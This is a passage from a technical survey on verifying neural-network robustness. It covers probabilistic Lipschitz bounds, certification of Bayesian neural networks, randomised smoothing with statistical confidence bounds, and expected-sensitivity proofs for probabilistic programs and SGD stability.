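Mangal and colleagues tested PROLIP on image generators that take 100 random numbers. They placed boxes of three sizes around each of five random centres. The table gives the resulting bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

| Half-width of the box for $z$ | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, large network |
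|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10.7 to 17.5 | 181,400 to 325,200 | $5.3$ to $6.7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 0.001 | 115.4 | 421,800 | $8.07 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 0.1 | 115.4 | 421,800 | $8.07 \times 10^{14}$ |

At half-widths of 0.001 and 0.1, all five centres give the same value. The interval bounds on the generated images are then wide enough to cover the classifier's entire input space, so PROLIP returns a global bound. For the large network, the bound is useless at every half-width. A constant of $8 \times 10^{14}$ would allow the output to move by 0.8 when the input moves by $10^{-15}$.

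The large network also took much longer to analyse. The implementation writes out each convolution as a full matrix, the largest of which was 131,072 by 131,072. At 32 bits per entry, it takes up about 69 gigabytes, though nearly all its entries are zero. Sparse matrices and graphics processors would reduce the running time but would not tighten the bounds.

### Why the proof search fails in 100 dimensions

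PROLIP analyses one box at a time. To prove probabilistic Lipschitzness for the whole distribution, Mangal and colleagues sketch a search that runs PROLIP on many boxes. If a box's bound $k_U$ is at most $k$ and its inputs to $f$ are all within distance $r$ of each other, the search adds the guaranteed probability to a running total. It succeeds when the total reaches $1 - \varepsilon$. They do not specify how to choose the boxes, which must be disjoint so that the search doesn't count any pairs twice.

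They acknowledge that this test is too strict. The total is a lower bound on the probability that two inputs are close and also satisfy the Lipschitz bound, but the property concerns only close pairs. If random inputs are close with probability 0.2, the total cannot reach 0.9, however smooth the network is.

The search also records the total for all boxes with close inputs, whether or not they satisfy the Lipschitz bound. Dividing the first total by this one can give too large a ratio, because the second total leaves out every close pair that the search hasn't examined and so can be too small.

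A more serious obstacle is that the boxes have very small probabilities. A standard normal number lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.08. A box of half-width 0.1 in 100 dimensions therefore has probability at most about $10^{-110}$, and the probability that two draws both land in it is at most about $10^{-220}$.

More boxes don't solve the problem. If disjoint boxes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the probability that two independent draws land in the same box is

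$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i \cdot \sum_i p_i \;\le\; \max_i p_i.$$

Even if boxes of half-width 0.1 filled the whole space, the total would be at most about $10^{-110}$. A total of 0.9 would require at least one box with a probability of 0.9, which means a half-width of at least about 3.3 in all 100 dimensions. But in the experiments, PROLIP already fell back to its global bound at a half-width of 0.001. If that global bound were at most $k$, the search would be unnecessary.

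Calculating the conditional probability correctly would not help much either, because most close pairs do not share a box. If the boxes form a randomly placed grid, two values of $z$ that differ by a tenth of a box's width in each of the 100 coordinates land in the same box with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. A workable search would have to bound pairs from different boxes as well, or avoid using boxes.

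### Does it matter if an attacker picks the input?

Failures that random noise almost never causes can be easy for an attacker to find. Suppose the boundary between two labels is a flat plane at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from an image with 784 pixels, and each pixel has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The noise typically has a length of 2.8, but it moves the image across the plane only about once in 3.5 million samples, because only its component towards the plane matters. An attacker who moves the image directly towards the plane can cross it with a change just over 0.5 long, less than a fifth of the typical length of the noise.

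Mangal and colleagues accept this limit and propose their property for settings without an attacker. They argue that nearby inputs in such settings are not all equally likely, and that a failure on a very improbable one may be acceptable. They also think worst-case requirements are so strong that practical networks are unlikely to meet them. Weng and colleagues point to ordinary sources of random error, such as rounding, preprocessing and background noise. Such errors can matter in practice, since Hosseini and colleagues fooled Google's image-recognition service with random noise alone.

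Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. Nobody chooses the sensor noise in a landing rocket to make it fail, whereas people who want to get past a chatbot's filter will try many wordings until one works. An optimisation program that searches for the input with the highest predicted score can also act like an attacker, because it will tend to find inputs for which the prediction is wrong.

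The guarantee can also fail without an attacker if the assumed distribution is wrong. In the two-ReLU example, if $x_1$ actually varies only between 0 and 0.5, the probability that $y > 0.5$ drops from 61/64 to 13/16. In general, if the true distribution is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the assumed one, the probability can drop by at most $\delta$. Engineers may be able to estimate $\delta$ for a sensor with a few readings, but they have no practical way to do so for photographs.

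Mangal and colleagues reply that a proof for some standard distribution still gives useful information when the true one is unknown. In their later paper, they add that generative models are improving rapidly. That makes the assumption more plausible, but a proof about a generator's images doesn't cover the kinds of image the generator never produces.

One can also treat natural variation as random and deliberate changes as worst-case:

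$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,\forall x' \in B(x):\ \operatorname{label} f(x') = \operatorname{label} f(x)\,\big] \;\ge\; \eta,$$

where $B(x)$ is the perturbation set around $x$. Certified accuracy on a random test set gives a statistical lower estimate of this probability and requires no model of $D$, only test images drawn from it. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is about one percentage point.

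## What can be proved when the network itself is random?

The weights of a Bayesian neural network follow a posterior distribution. Programs can usually only approximate this distribution, either with an independent Gaussian for each weight or with a list of sampled weight vectors. To make a prediction, they draw several networks and average their outputs. The ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (2026), for example, uses 100 draws per prediction. If the outputs differ, the user can see that the prediction is uncertain.

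### Three claims about a random network

Let $B$ be the perturbation set, $S$ the set of acceptable outputs and $f_w$ the network with weights $w$. A robustness claim can concern any of three quantities:

- the safe-network probability $\Pr_w[\forall x' \in B:\ f_w(x') \in S]$, the chance that one drawn network is safe on the whole perturbation set;
- the pointwise probability $\min_{x' \in B} \Pr_w[f_w(x') \in S]$, the chance of an acceptable output at the worst single input;
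- the averaged prediction, which has to be acceptable for every $x'$ in $B$. This is the decision robustness of the opening section.

In the opening section's example, ten equally likely networks each fail on a different one of ten inputs, so the safe-network probability is 0 and the pointwise probability is 0.9. If every network puts nearly all its probability on one label, their averaged prediction is correct on all ten inputs. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that the safe-network probability never exceeds the pointwise one, because a network that is safe everywhere is also safe at the worst point.

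Which probability matters depends on how people use the network. If a manufacturer draws one network and installs it in every car, an attacker can study that network, so the safe-network probability matters. If the program draws a new network for each input, the attacker has to choose the input before the draw, so the pointwise probability matters.

The average prediction may not be robust even when a randomly drawn network is very likely to be safe. Suppose the correct label is A, and 90% of the networks are safe but favour A only narrowly, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The other 10% give B a probability of 1. The average is then 0.36 for A and 0.415 for B, so the average prediction is wrong even though 90% of the networks are right. A majority vote of the networks would choose A.

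### Adding up safe boxes of weights

Matthew Wicker and co-workers found a way to compute a lower bound on the probability that a random network is safe. Like the verifiers in the previous section, their method adds up the probabilities of safe boxes, but the boxes contain weights instead of inputs.

Take the two-line program from the opening section and make its slope random:

$$y = \max(0,\ w\,x + 1), \qquad w \sim \text{Normal}(2,\ 0.5^2).$$

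The input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the requirement is $y \ge 2$. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a weight, say 2.2, and puts a box around it. With a margin of one standard deviation, the box is $[1.7, 2.7]$.
2. It propagates the weight box and the input box together with IBP. The product $w\,x$ is smallest at a corner, $1.7 \cdot 0.9 = 1.53$, so $y \ge 2.53$ and the whole box is safe.
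3. It adds the probability of the box, 0.645, to the lower bound.
4. It repeats this with new draws, without counting overlaps twice. A draw of 1.3 gives the box $[0.8, 1.8]$ and the bound $y \ge 1.72$. The verifier discards this box, although most of it is safe.

The requirement actually holds for every $w$ above 1.11, a range that has probability 0.962. More boxes would bring the lower bound closer to this value. The same procedure gives an upper bound if the verifier looks for boxes in which every network violates the requirement.

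With many weights, however, a box contains very little probability. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) gives the example of a network with 1,000 weights. A box that extends three standard deviations in both directions contains any one weight with probability 0.997, but all 1,000 with probability only about 0.07. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons has 101,770 weights and biases. A single box must extend about 4.5 standard deviations in every direction to contain half the probability, and IBP must prove that every combination of weights inside it is safe.

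This works only if the posterior is very narrow. In the six MNIST networks that Batten and colleagues reused from Wicker's 2020 experiments, the weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001, so the networks are almost deterministic.

The problem also casts doubt on some published figures. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* divides the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and reports a safe-network probability above 0.98 for 74% of them. The stated settings are five boxes per region with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. But each network has more than 1,000 weights, so five such boxes contain less than 0.002% of the probability. Either the margin was wider than stated or the probabilities are wrong. The paper's results for MNIST digits and traffic signs have the same problem. Batten and colleagues found an error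 in the 2020 code that affected this calculation, and corrected it for their comparison.

None of this arises if the posterior is represented by a list of sampled weight vectors. The verifier can check each network on the list, and the share that passes is a lower bound on the probability that the network is safe. But the certificate covers only the networks on the list, and the list is an approximation of the posterior.

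### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues' first algorithm, PIE, keeps enlarging each box until the proof fails. In the example, the box around 2.2 can grow from $[1.7, 2.7]$ to $[1.2, 3.2]$, which has probability 0.937. The proof fails at the next step, $[0.7, 3.7]$. Their second algorithm, GIE, also uses the gradient. Since $y$ rises with $w$, GIE extends the box faster upwards than downwards. If it moves twice as fast upwards, it reaches $[1.2, 4.2]$, which has probability 0.945.

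The table shows the average lower bound per image. All three methods had the same limit on calls to linear bound propagation, and Batten and colleagues tuned the size of the fixed boxes to get the best results from the older method.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Perturbation radius | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer of 128 | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
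| MNIST, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 50, wider posterior | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72% | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The bounds vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, 89% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. Growing the boxes helps most with the images in between. On one CIFAR-10 image, using the gradient raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

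The CIFAR-10 row has a perturbation radius of 0, so its certificates bound only the probability that a randomly drawn network classifies the unaltered image correctly. Only the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 network are random. The largest MNIST network, with 1.9 million weights and biases, got no useful bound.

### Averaging before bounding

With a weight box, the verifier must allow for the worst weights in the box. This is unnecessary for the averaged prediction, because very high and very low weights partly cancel. In the example, $w\,x + 1$ is Gaussian with mean $2x + 1$ and standard deviation $0.5x$. It is almost never negative, so the ReLU has practically no effect and the average output is $2x + 1$, which lies between 2.8 and 3.2, as for the fixed network. A box of three standard deviations would allow outputs from 1.45 to 4.85.

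Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, apply this idea to networks with several layers. They begin with the last layer and express its average output as a function of the neurons before it. They then average this function over the weights of the layer before, and continue back to the input. This is correct if the weights of different layers are independent. The averages have convenient formulas. If a ReLU's input has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its average output is

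$$m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal number lies below a given value and $\varphi$ is its density. Since this function is curved, the verifier encloses it between linear pieces. The final bounds hold with certainty for the full Gaussian posterior.

On MNIST, the method proved the averaged prediction robust up to an average radius of 0.015 for one hidden layer of 64 neurons, 0.0049 for two layers of 256 and 0.0032 for three layers of 64. The corresponding radii for an earlier method by Berrada and co-workers were 0.0102, 0.0023 and 0.0016, even though it cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, this cutoff keeps only 0.1% of the posterior.

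Depth remains a serious difficulty. On a robot-arm dataset, Adams and colleagues bounded the average output to within 0.04 for one hidden layer of 256 neurons. With three such layers, the width of the bound was 69.5, even though the perturbation radius was 20 times smaller. All these radii are much smaller than the 0.1 to 0.3 at which verifiers can certify specially trained fixed networks on MNIST.

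Bounds on the average can also prove that a network stays uncertain. If the upper bound for every label is below, say, 0.55, no perturbation in the set can make the network confident. Such a proof is useful for images that belong to none of the known classes, such as a nonsense traffic sign.

### Sampling networks instead

Sampling avoids the problem with the number of weights. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* draws networks from the posterior and verifies each one. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 networks are enough to estimate the safe-network probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many weights each network has. But each network needs its own proof over the whole perturbation set. If the verifier runs out of time on some networks, those networks must count as unsafe for the lower bound to remain valid.

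In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sample the inputs as well as the networks. They run random networks on random inputs and enclose all the outputs in a polytope, a shape with flat sides. For a network with ten outputs and a polytope with 20 sides, about 6,200 independent samples guarantee with at least 99.99% confidence that a new output falls outside the polytope with probability at most 1%. The method needs no verifier, but because the inputs are random, the guarantee does not cover those an attacker would choose. As described, the method also pairs every sampled input with every sampled network. Outputs of the same network are not independent, so the stated confidence is too high unless each network gets only one input.

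The same work bounds the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 25%. An ordinary average can look good even if a few networks are confidently wrong. This bound needs a much larger sample. With ten outputs, one term of the error shrinks only with the tenth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 1,024 times as many samples.

Other papers prove less. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and Lahijanian, 2024) replaces the random network with a simpler random function and bounds the Kantorovich distance between the two, but only at a finite set of inputs. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests its networks only with attacks, on MNIST and two small regression datasets.

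Randomness is easier to handle when it enters at a few neurons than at every weight. A variational autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of random numbers and reconstructs the input from them. With 32 such numbers, a box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean in each dimension contains 92% of the probability, compared with 7% for 1,000 random weights. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) uses the structure of these networks to reduce their certified training to certified training of fixed networks.

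### Noise that smooths a threshold

So far randomness has made proofs harder. Noise that a designer adds on purpose can make them easier.

A car's transmission controller that switches gear at a threshold speed $t$ has no finite Lipschitz constant, as an earlier section showed. Suppose the controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the speed $x$ before comparing it with $t$. The probability of the higher gear is then $\Phi((x - t)/\sigma)$, which rises gradually with $x$. Its slope is greatest at the threshold, where it equals $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this maximum slope is about 0.8, so changing the speed by 0.1 changes the probability of the higher gear by at most 0.08.

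A similar bound holds for any program that sees only the noisy input. Take two inputs at Euclidean distance $d$. The noise turns them into two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, which differ only along the line that joins their centres. The event that best tells them apart is "closer to the second centre than to the first". It has probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$ under one cloud and $\Phi(-d/2\sigma)$ under the other, so the total variation distance is

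$$TV = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \;\le\; \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

No further computation can increase this distance, because every event about the output is also an event about the noisy input. The output distribution is therefore Lipschitz in total variation with constant at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. This constant doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of inputs.

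Randomised smoothing uses this to certify classifiers. It turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \text{the label } c \text{ with the highest } \Pr[f(x + \epsilon) = c], \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Cohen and co-workers proved the standard guarantee for $g$ in 2019, which is that its label stays constant within a certain Euclidean radius. The paper applies the same technique to heat maps that explain a classifier's decisions, and certifies them pixel by pixel.

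### How large is the certified radius?

Suppose that noisy copies of an input get label A with probability $p_A = 0.9$ and label B with probability $p_B = 0.1$, and that $\sigma = 0.5$. The total variation bound already gives a certificate, because perturbing the input can lower $p_A$ and raise $p_B$ by at most the total variation distance. Label A therefore stays more likely than B as long as this distance is below 0.4, which holds up to a radius of 0.52.

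Cohen's argument gives more, because it uses the probabilities themselves and not just the gap between them. It looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with $p_A$ and $p_B$:

1. Let the attacker shift the input by a vector of length $d$. The shift moves the whole noise cloud. Points behind the original centre, as seen along the direction of the shift, become less likely, and points well ahead of it become more likely. How much the density changes depends only on a point's position along this direction.
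2. A therefore loses the most if its region consists of the points furthest back, up to a total probability of $p_A$. This region is a half-space, whose edge lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of the centre. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$.
3. After the shift, the edge is only $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d$ ahead of the new centre, so A's probability is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$.
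4. In the same way, B's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$.

A stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma$ is larger than $\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma$, which means that $d$ must be smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

In the example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, so the radius is 0.64. For two labels, this is the largest radius anyone can prove without knowing more about $f$, because a classifier with a flat boundary changes its label at exactly this distance. Researchers have also derived certificates from differential privacy and from other measures of distance between distributions. According to *Position* (2025), however, worst-case arguments like this one have performed best.

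The order of the probability and the "for all" explains why smoothing works for networks that α,β-CROWN cannot handle. With an undefended image classifier, an attacker may be able to find, for almost any fixed draw of the noise, a perturbation in the ball that changes the label. The counterpart of the safe-network probability would then be close to 0. The smoothed classifier can still have a certified radius of 0.64, because certification only requires A to be the most likely label at each point separately, with new noise each time.

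### Confidence intervals for sampled certificates

For a large network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the certifier estimates it. It first runs the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies of the input to pick a candidate label A. It then draws a second, independent batch and counts how often A occurs. The second batch is necessary because A was chosen for its high count in the first batch, so that count tends to overestimate $p_A$.

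Suppose A occurs 930 times in 1,000. The certifier cannot use 0.93 as $p_A$, because the true value may be lower. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the smallest $p_A$ for which a count of 930 or more would have a chance of, say, 0.001, which here is about 0.90. Since all other labels together have a probability of at most 0.10, the certifier can set $p_B = 0.10$, which gives the radius of 0.64. Using 0.93 would have given an unjustified radius of 0.74.

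The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee. It covers every perturbation in the ball but has up to a 0.001 chance of being wrong. Among 10,000 such certificates, up to ten may be wrong on average.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$:

| Noisy copies, all with label A | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
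|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Large radii thus require many copies, while extra confidence reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies, lowering the failure probability from 0.001 to one in ten million reduces the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are correct.

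The deployed classifier needs similar care because it votes over a finite number of copies. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 20 copies per prediction in its attack tests. If the true $p_A$ is 0.6 and B has the remaining 0.4, a vote over 20 copies picks B about 13% of the time and ties about 12% of the time. A certificate for the ideal smoothed classifier doesn't cover these errors. The program can guard against them by abstaining when the lead is too small to be statistically reliable.

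In those tests, the share of inputs that withstood attack was always higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to its use of only 200 samples per certificate. But the attacks targeted a substitute model rather than the detector, so stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap.

### The cost of many noisy copies

At 1,000 network runs per second, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes 100 seconds, and certifying 10,000 test images takes more than eleven days. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant needs only one run per image. Smoothing works with any classifier, but the classifier has to be trained on noisy images for good accuracy.

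*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10 that show the effect of such training. It measures a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Other noise, such as Laplace noise, is a common choice for this measure. At radius 0.5, an earlier smoothing method with Laplace noise certified 60.4% of the images when the network had been trained on noisy images and 12.8% when it had not.

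The paper's own method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network by a linear function around the input, calculates how the noise passes through this function and describes the resulting label probabilities with a standard distribution. This makes certification nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The reported certified accuracy also rises, for example to 81.0% at radius 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

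However, a linear approximation can be inaccurate even a short distance away. The function $x + 4\max(0, x - 1.5)$ from the previous section has slope 1 around $x = 1$, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise moves 16% of the copies past 1.5, where the slope is 5. Without a proven bound on such errors, the 81.0% is an estimate and not comparable with the earlier certificates.

### Limits in high dimensions

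The certified Euclidean radius does not depend on the number of pixels, but the box that a ball of that radius covers shrinks as the number of pixels grows. To cover a box of radius $\varepsilon$, the ball must reach the corners, which are $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ from the center for $n$ inputs. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a box of radius 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 150,528 inputs at the usual resolution, the same radius covers a box of only 0.42/255, less than half a brightness step.

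To cover a box of radius 8/255 on ImageNet, smoothing would need a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the difference between black and white and too much noise for any classifier to recognise much in the images.

More noise also changes what the smoothed classifier can represent. Suppose inputs between $-0.5$ and 0.5 belong to class A and all others to class B. With $\sigma = 1$, a noisy copy of the input 0 stays within this range with a probability of 0.38, so the smoothed classifier never outputs A, even at the centre of the class. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 result that smoothing shrinks decision regions in this way and makes accuracy uneven across classes. A classifier can therefore have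 high overall certified accuracy and still misclassify almost all inputs from one class.

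## What replaces the Lipschitz constant when a program draws random numbers?

Expected sensitivity replaces the Lipschitz constant when a program draws random numbers. A program has expected sensitivity $K$ if, for any two inputs at distance $d$, its runs on them can be coupled so that the paired outputs are on average at most $Kd$ apart.

*Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) proposed this notion in a slightly more general form, with the bound $\alpha d + \beta$. The constant $\beta$ is useful for programs that add a little distance of their own. These bounds compose, so if a second program with constants $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ follows the first, the average distance after both is at most $\alpha'(\alpha d + \beta) + \beta'$.

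The meaning of the bound depends on how we measure the distance between outputs. If the outputs are numbers and we use their difference, the average outputs of the two runs differ by at most the bound. If different outputs are always at least 1 apart, the bound also limits the total variation distance.

### One coupling proves an upper bound

The Kantorovich distance is the smallest average distance over all couplings, so any single coupling gives an upper bound on it. Take a program of two lines:

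```
r := sample(1 or -1, each with probability 0.5)
x := 0.5*x + r
```

Suppose one run starts at $x = 3$ and the other at $x = 3.1$. If both runs use the same $r$, their outputs are always 0.05 apart. If they draw $r$ independently, they get different values half the time, and their outputs are then about 2 apart, so the average distance is 1.025. Both 0.05 and 1.025 are correct upper bounds, but only 0.05 is useful. It is also the best possible bound, because the average outputs are 1.5 and 1.55, and no coupling can make the average distance smaller than the difference between the averages.

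The same coupling works for every pair of starting values and always halves the distance. The program therefore has expected sensitivity 0.5.

### Carrying a distance backwards through a program

The calculus of Aguirre and colleagues finds such bounds one command at a time. It starts with a distance $\mathcal{E}$ between the final states of two runs and works backwards, turning $\mathcal{E}$ into a distance between the states before each command. The result is a relational pre-expectation, written $\widetilde{rpe}(c, \mathcal{E})$. It is a function of the two starting states and an upper bound on the Kantorovich distance between the two output distributions of the program $c$. In the rules below, the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two runs.

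The rule for **assignment** replaces the variable with the assigned expression in both runs. For `x := 0.5*x + r`, the distance $|x_1 - x_2|$ becomes $|0.5x_1 + r_1 - 0.5x_2 - r_2|$.

The exact rule for sampling takes the smallest average distance over all couplings of the two draws. Since this is often hard to compute, a second rule lets the prover pick any coupling. If the draw is uniform over a finite set, any one-to-one matching of the values is a valid coupling, and the matching may depend on the current states of both runs. Here we match each value with itself, so $r_1 = r_2$ and the distance becomes $0.5|x_1 - x_2|$.

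**Sequence.** For $c$ followed by $c'$, first carry the distance back through $c'$, then carry the result back through $c$:

$$\widetilde{rpe}(c;c',\, \mathcal{E}) = \widetilde{rpe}\big(c,\, \widetilde{rpe}(c', \mathcal{E})\big).$$

**Branch.** If both runs take the same branch, use the bound for that branch. If they take different branches, the bound is infinite.

For a loop, the prover supplies an invariant $I$, which is again a function of two states, and checks three conditions. When both runs continue, carrying $I$ back through the loop body must give at most $I$. When both stop, $\mathcal{E}$ must be at most $I$. When only one stops, $I$ must be infinite. If all three hold, $I$ is a valid bound for the whole loop.

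Suppose a loop repeats the two-line program $T$ times, with a counter $t$ that starts at 0. A suitable invariant is

$$I = 0.5^{\,T-t}\,|x_1 - x_2| \quad \text{if } t_1 = t_2, \text{ and } \infty \text{ otherwise.}$$

Each round raises $t$ by one and halves the distance, so carrying $I$ back through the body gives $I$ again. When the loop ends, $t = T$ and $I$ equals $|x_1 - x_2|$. At the start, $I$ is $0.5^T|x_1 - x_2|$, so this is the bound for the loop. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of the initial distance remains.

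Aguirre and colleagues prove their calculus sound for discrete distributions, such as those of coin tosses and dice, but not for Gaussian noise. *Induction and Recursion Principles in a Higher-Order Quantitative Logic for Probability* (Bacci and Møgelberg, 2025) also covers continuous distributions, provided that no distance exceeds 1. In this logic, the value of the formula $x = y$ is the distance between $x$ and $y$, and a function's type records its Lipschitz constant.

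### Why exact distances do not compose

It would be natural to compute the exact Kantorovich distance for each command and combine the results. Aguirre and colleagues show that this can fail, with a program that tosses two fair coins:

```
if b then x := toss else y := toss
if b then y := toss else x := toss
```

Let $b$ be true in the first run and false in the second. Let the distance be 0 if the runs agree on both $x$ and $y$, and 1 otherwise. In each run, the final values of $x$ and $y$ are independent fair coin flips. The output distributions are therefore identical, so their Kantorovich distance is 0.

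The backward calculation starts at the second line, where the first run has its $x$ and is about to toss for $y$, while the second run has its $y$ and is about to toss for $x$. The runs agree only if each new toss matches the value the other run already has for that variable. Each match has probability ½, so even the best coupling, which makes both matches happen together, leaves the runs disagreeing half the time. This holds whatever values the first line produced, so the first line cannot improve the result, and the combined answer is ½ instead of 0.

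The best coupling for the whole program matches the first run's first toss with the second run's second toss. A step-by-step calculation cannot do this, because it couples the two runs' first tosses before it reaches the second ones.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers loses precision for a similar reason. In the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, each layer's constant was exact, but their product was 4, while the network's true constant was 2. For both programs and networks, combining bounds for separate steps gives a valid upper bound that may be too large.

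### Programs that forget their starting point

Some programs bring any two runs together, however far apart they start. Aguirre and colleagues prove this for TD(0), an algorithm from reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward an agent will collect from each state of its environment under a fixed policy. It keeps a table $V$ with one estimate per state. In each round, and for every state $i$, it draws an action, a reward $r$ and a next state $j$, and computes

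$$V_{\text{new}}[i] = (1-\alpha)\,V[i] + \alpha\,(r + \gamma V[j]).$$

The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the value of later rewards, is below 1.

If two runs start with different tables but share all their draws, the reward cancels when we subtract one table from the other. If no entry differs by more than $D$ before a round, no entry differs by more than $(1 - \alpha + \alpha\gamma)D$ after it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 0.99, so 1,000 rounds shrink the largest difference to 0.004% of its initial size. The proof therefore shows that, after many rounds, all starting tables lead to nearly the same distribution of estimates. It does not show that these estimates are correct.

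Sharing the draws is sometimes a poor choice. For example, suppose a program holds a string of $N$ bits and repeatedly draws a number from 0 to $N$, flipping the bit with that number or doing nothing if the number is 0. If two runs share their draws, they always flip the same bit, so the bits that differ at the start differ forever.

A better coupling has a special rule for the positions where the two runs differ. If there are several, it arranges them in a circle, and whenever the first run flips one of them, the second run flips the next one. The two runs then agree at both positions. If only one position differs, the second run does nothing when the first flips that bit, and flips it when the first does nothing. Each run on its own still draws its numbers uniformly. On average, a step multiplies the share of differing bits by $(N-1)/(N+1)$.

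For 10 bits, the share after 35 steps is at most $(9/11)^{35}$, or 0.00089. Unequal strings differ in at least a tenth of their bits, so the probability that the two runs still differ is at most ten times this bound, or 0.0089. The total variation distance between the output distributions is therefore also at most 0.0089, whatever the starting strings.

A lower bound needs a different argument, because a poor coupling doesn't rule out a better one. Aguirre and colleagues pick a function of the output and compare its average in the two runs. If one run starts with all zeros and the other with all ones, the average share of ones still differs by 0.00089 after 35 steps, and the total variation distance lies between 0.00089 and 0.0089.

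The same method applies to card shuffling. For a shuffle that repeatedly swaps two random cards in a deck of $N$, the step-by-step proof shows that $2N^2 \log N$ swaps are enough to get close to a uniformly random order. David Aldous's 1983 proof, which analyses the whole process at once, lowers this to a constant times $N^2$.

### How much can one training example change the result?

Training a model is also a randomised program, with the training set as its input. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, repeatedly picks a random example and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it:

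```
w := w0
for t = 1 to T do
    i := sample(uniform from 1 to n)
    w := w - a_t * (gradient of the loss on example i at w)
```

A training algorithm is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if replacing one of the $n$ training examples changes the average loss on any example by at most $\epsilon$. A stable algorithm cannot overfit much, because its result depends little on any single training example. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved the first stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015). Barthe, Espitau and colleagues then verified the result in a program logic, and Aguirre and colleagues gave a shorter proof with their calculus.

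The proof makes three assumptions. The loss is convex in the weights and changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in them. Its gradient has Lipschitz constant $\beta$. No step size $\alpha_t$ exceeds $2/\beta$. The proof then compares two runs whose training sets differ in one example:

1. Couple the runs so that both always pick the same index $i$.
2. With probability $1 - 1/n$, they see the same example. The step then doesn't increase the distance between their weights. With a single weight and a loss of constant curvature $h$, the step multiplies the distance by $|1 - \alpha_t h|$. This is at most 1, because convexity and the bound on the gradient keep $h$ between 0 and $\beta$.
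3. With probability $1/n$, they see the two different examples. Neither gradient is longer than $L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$.
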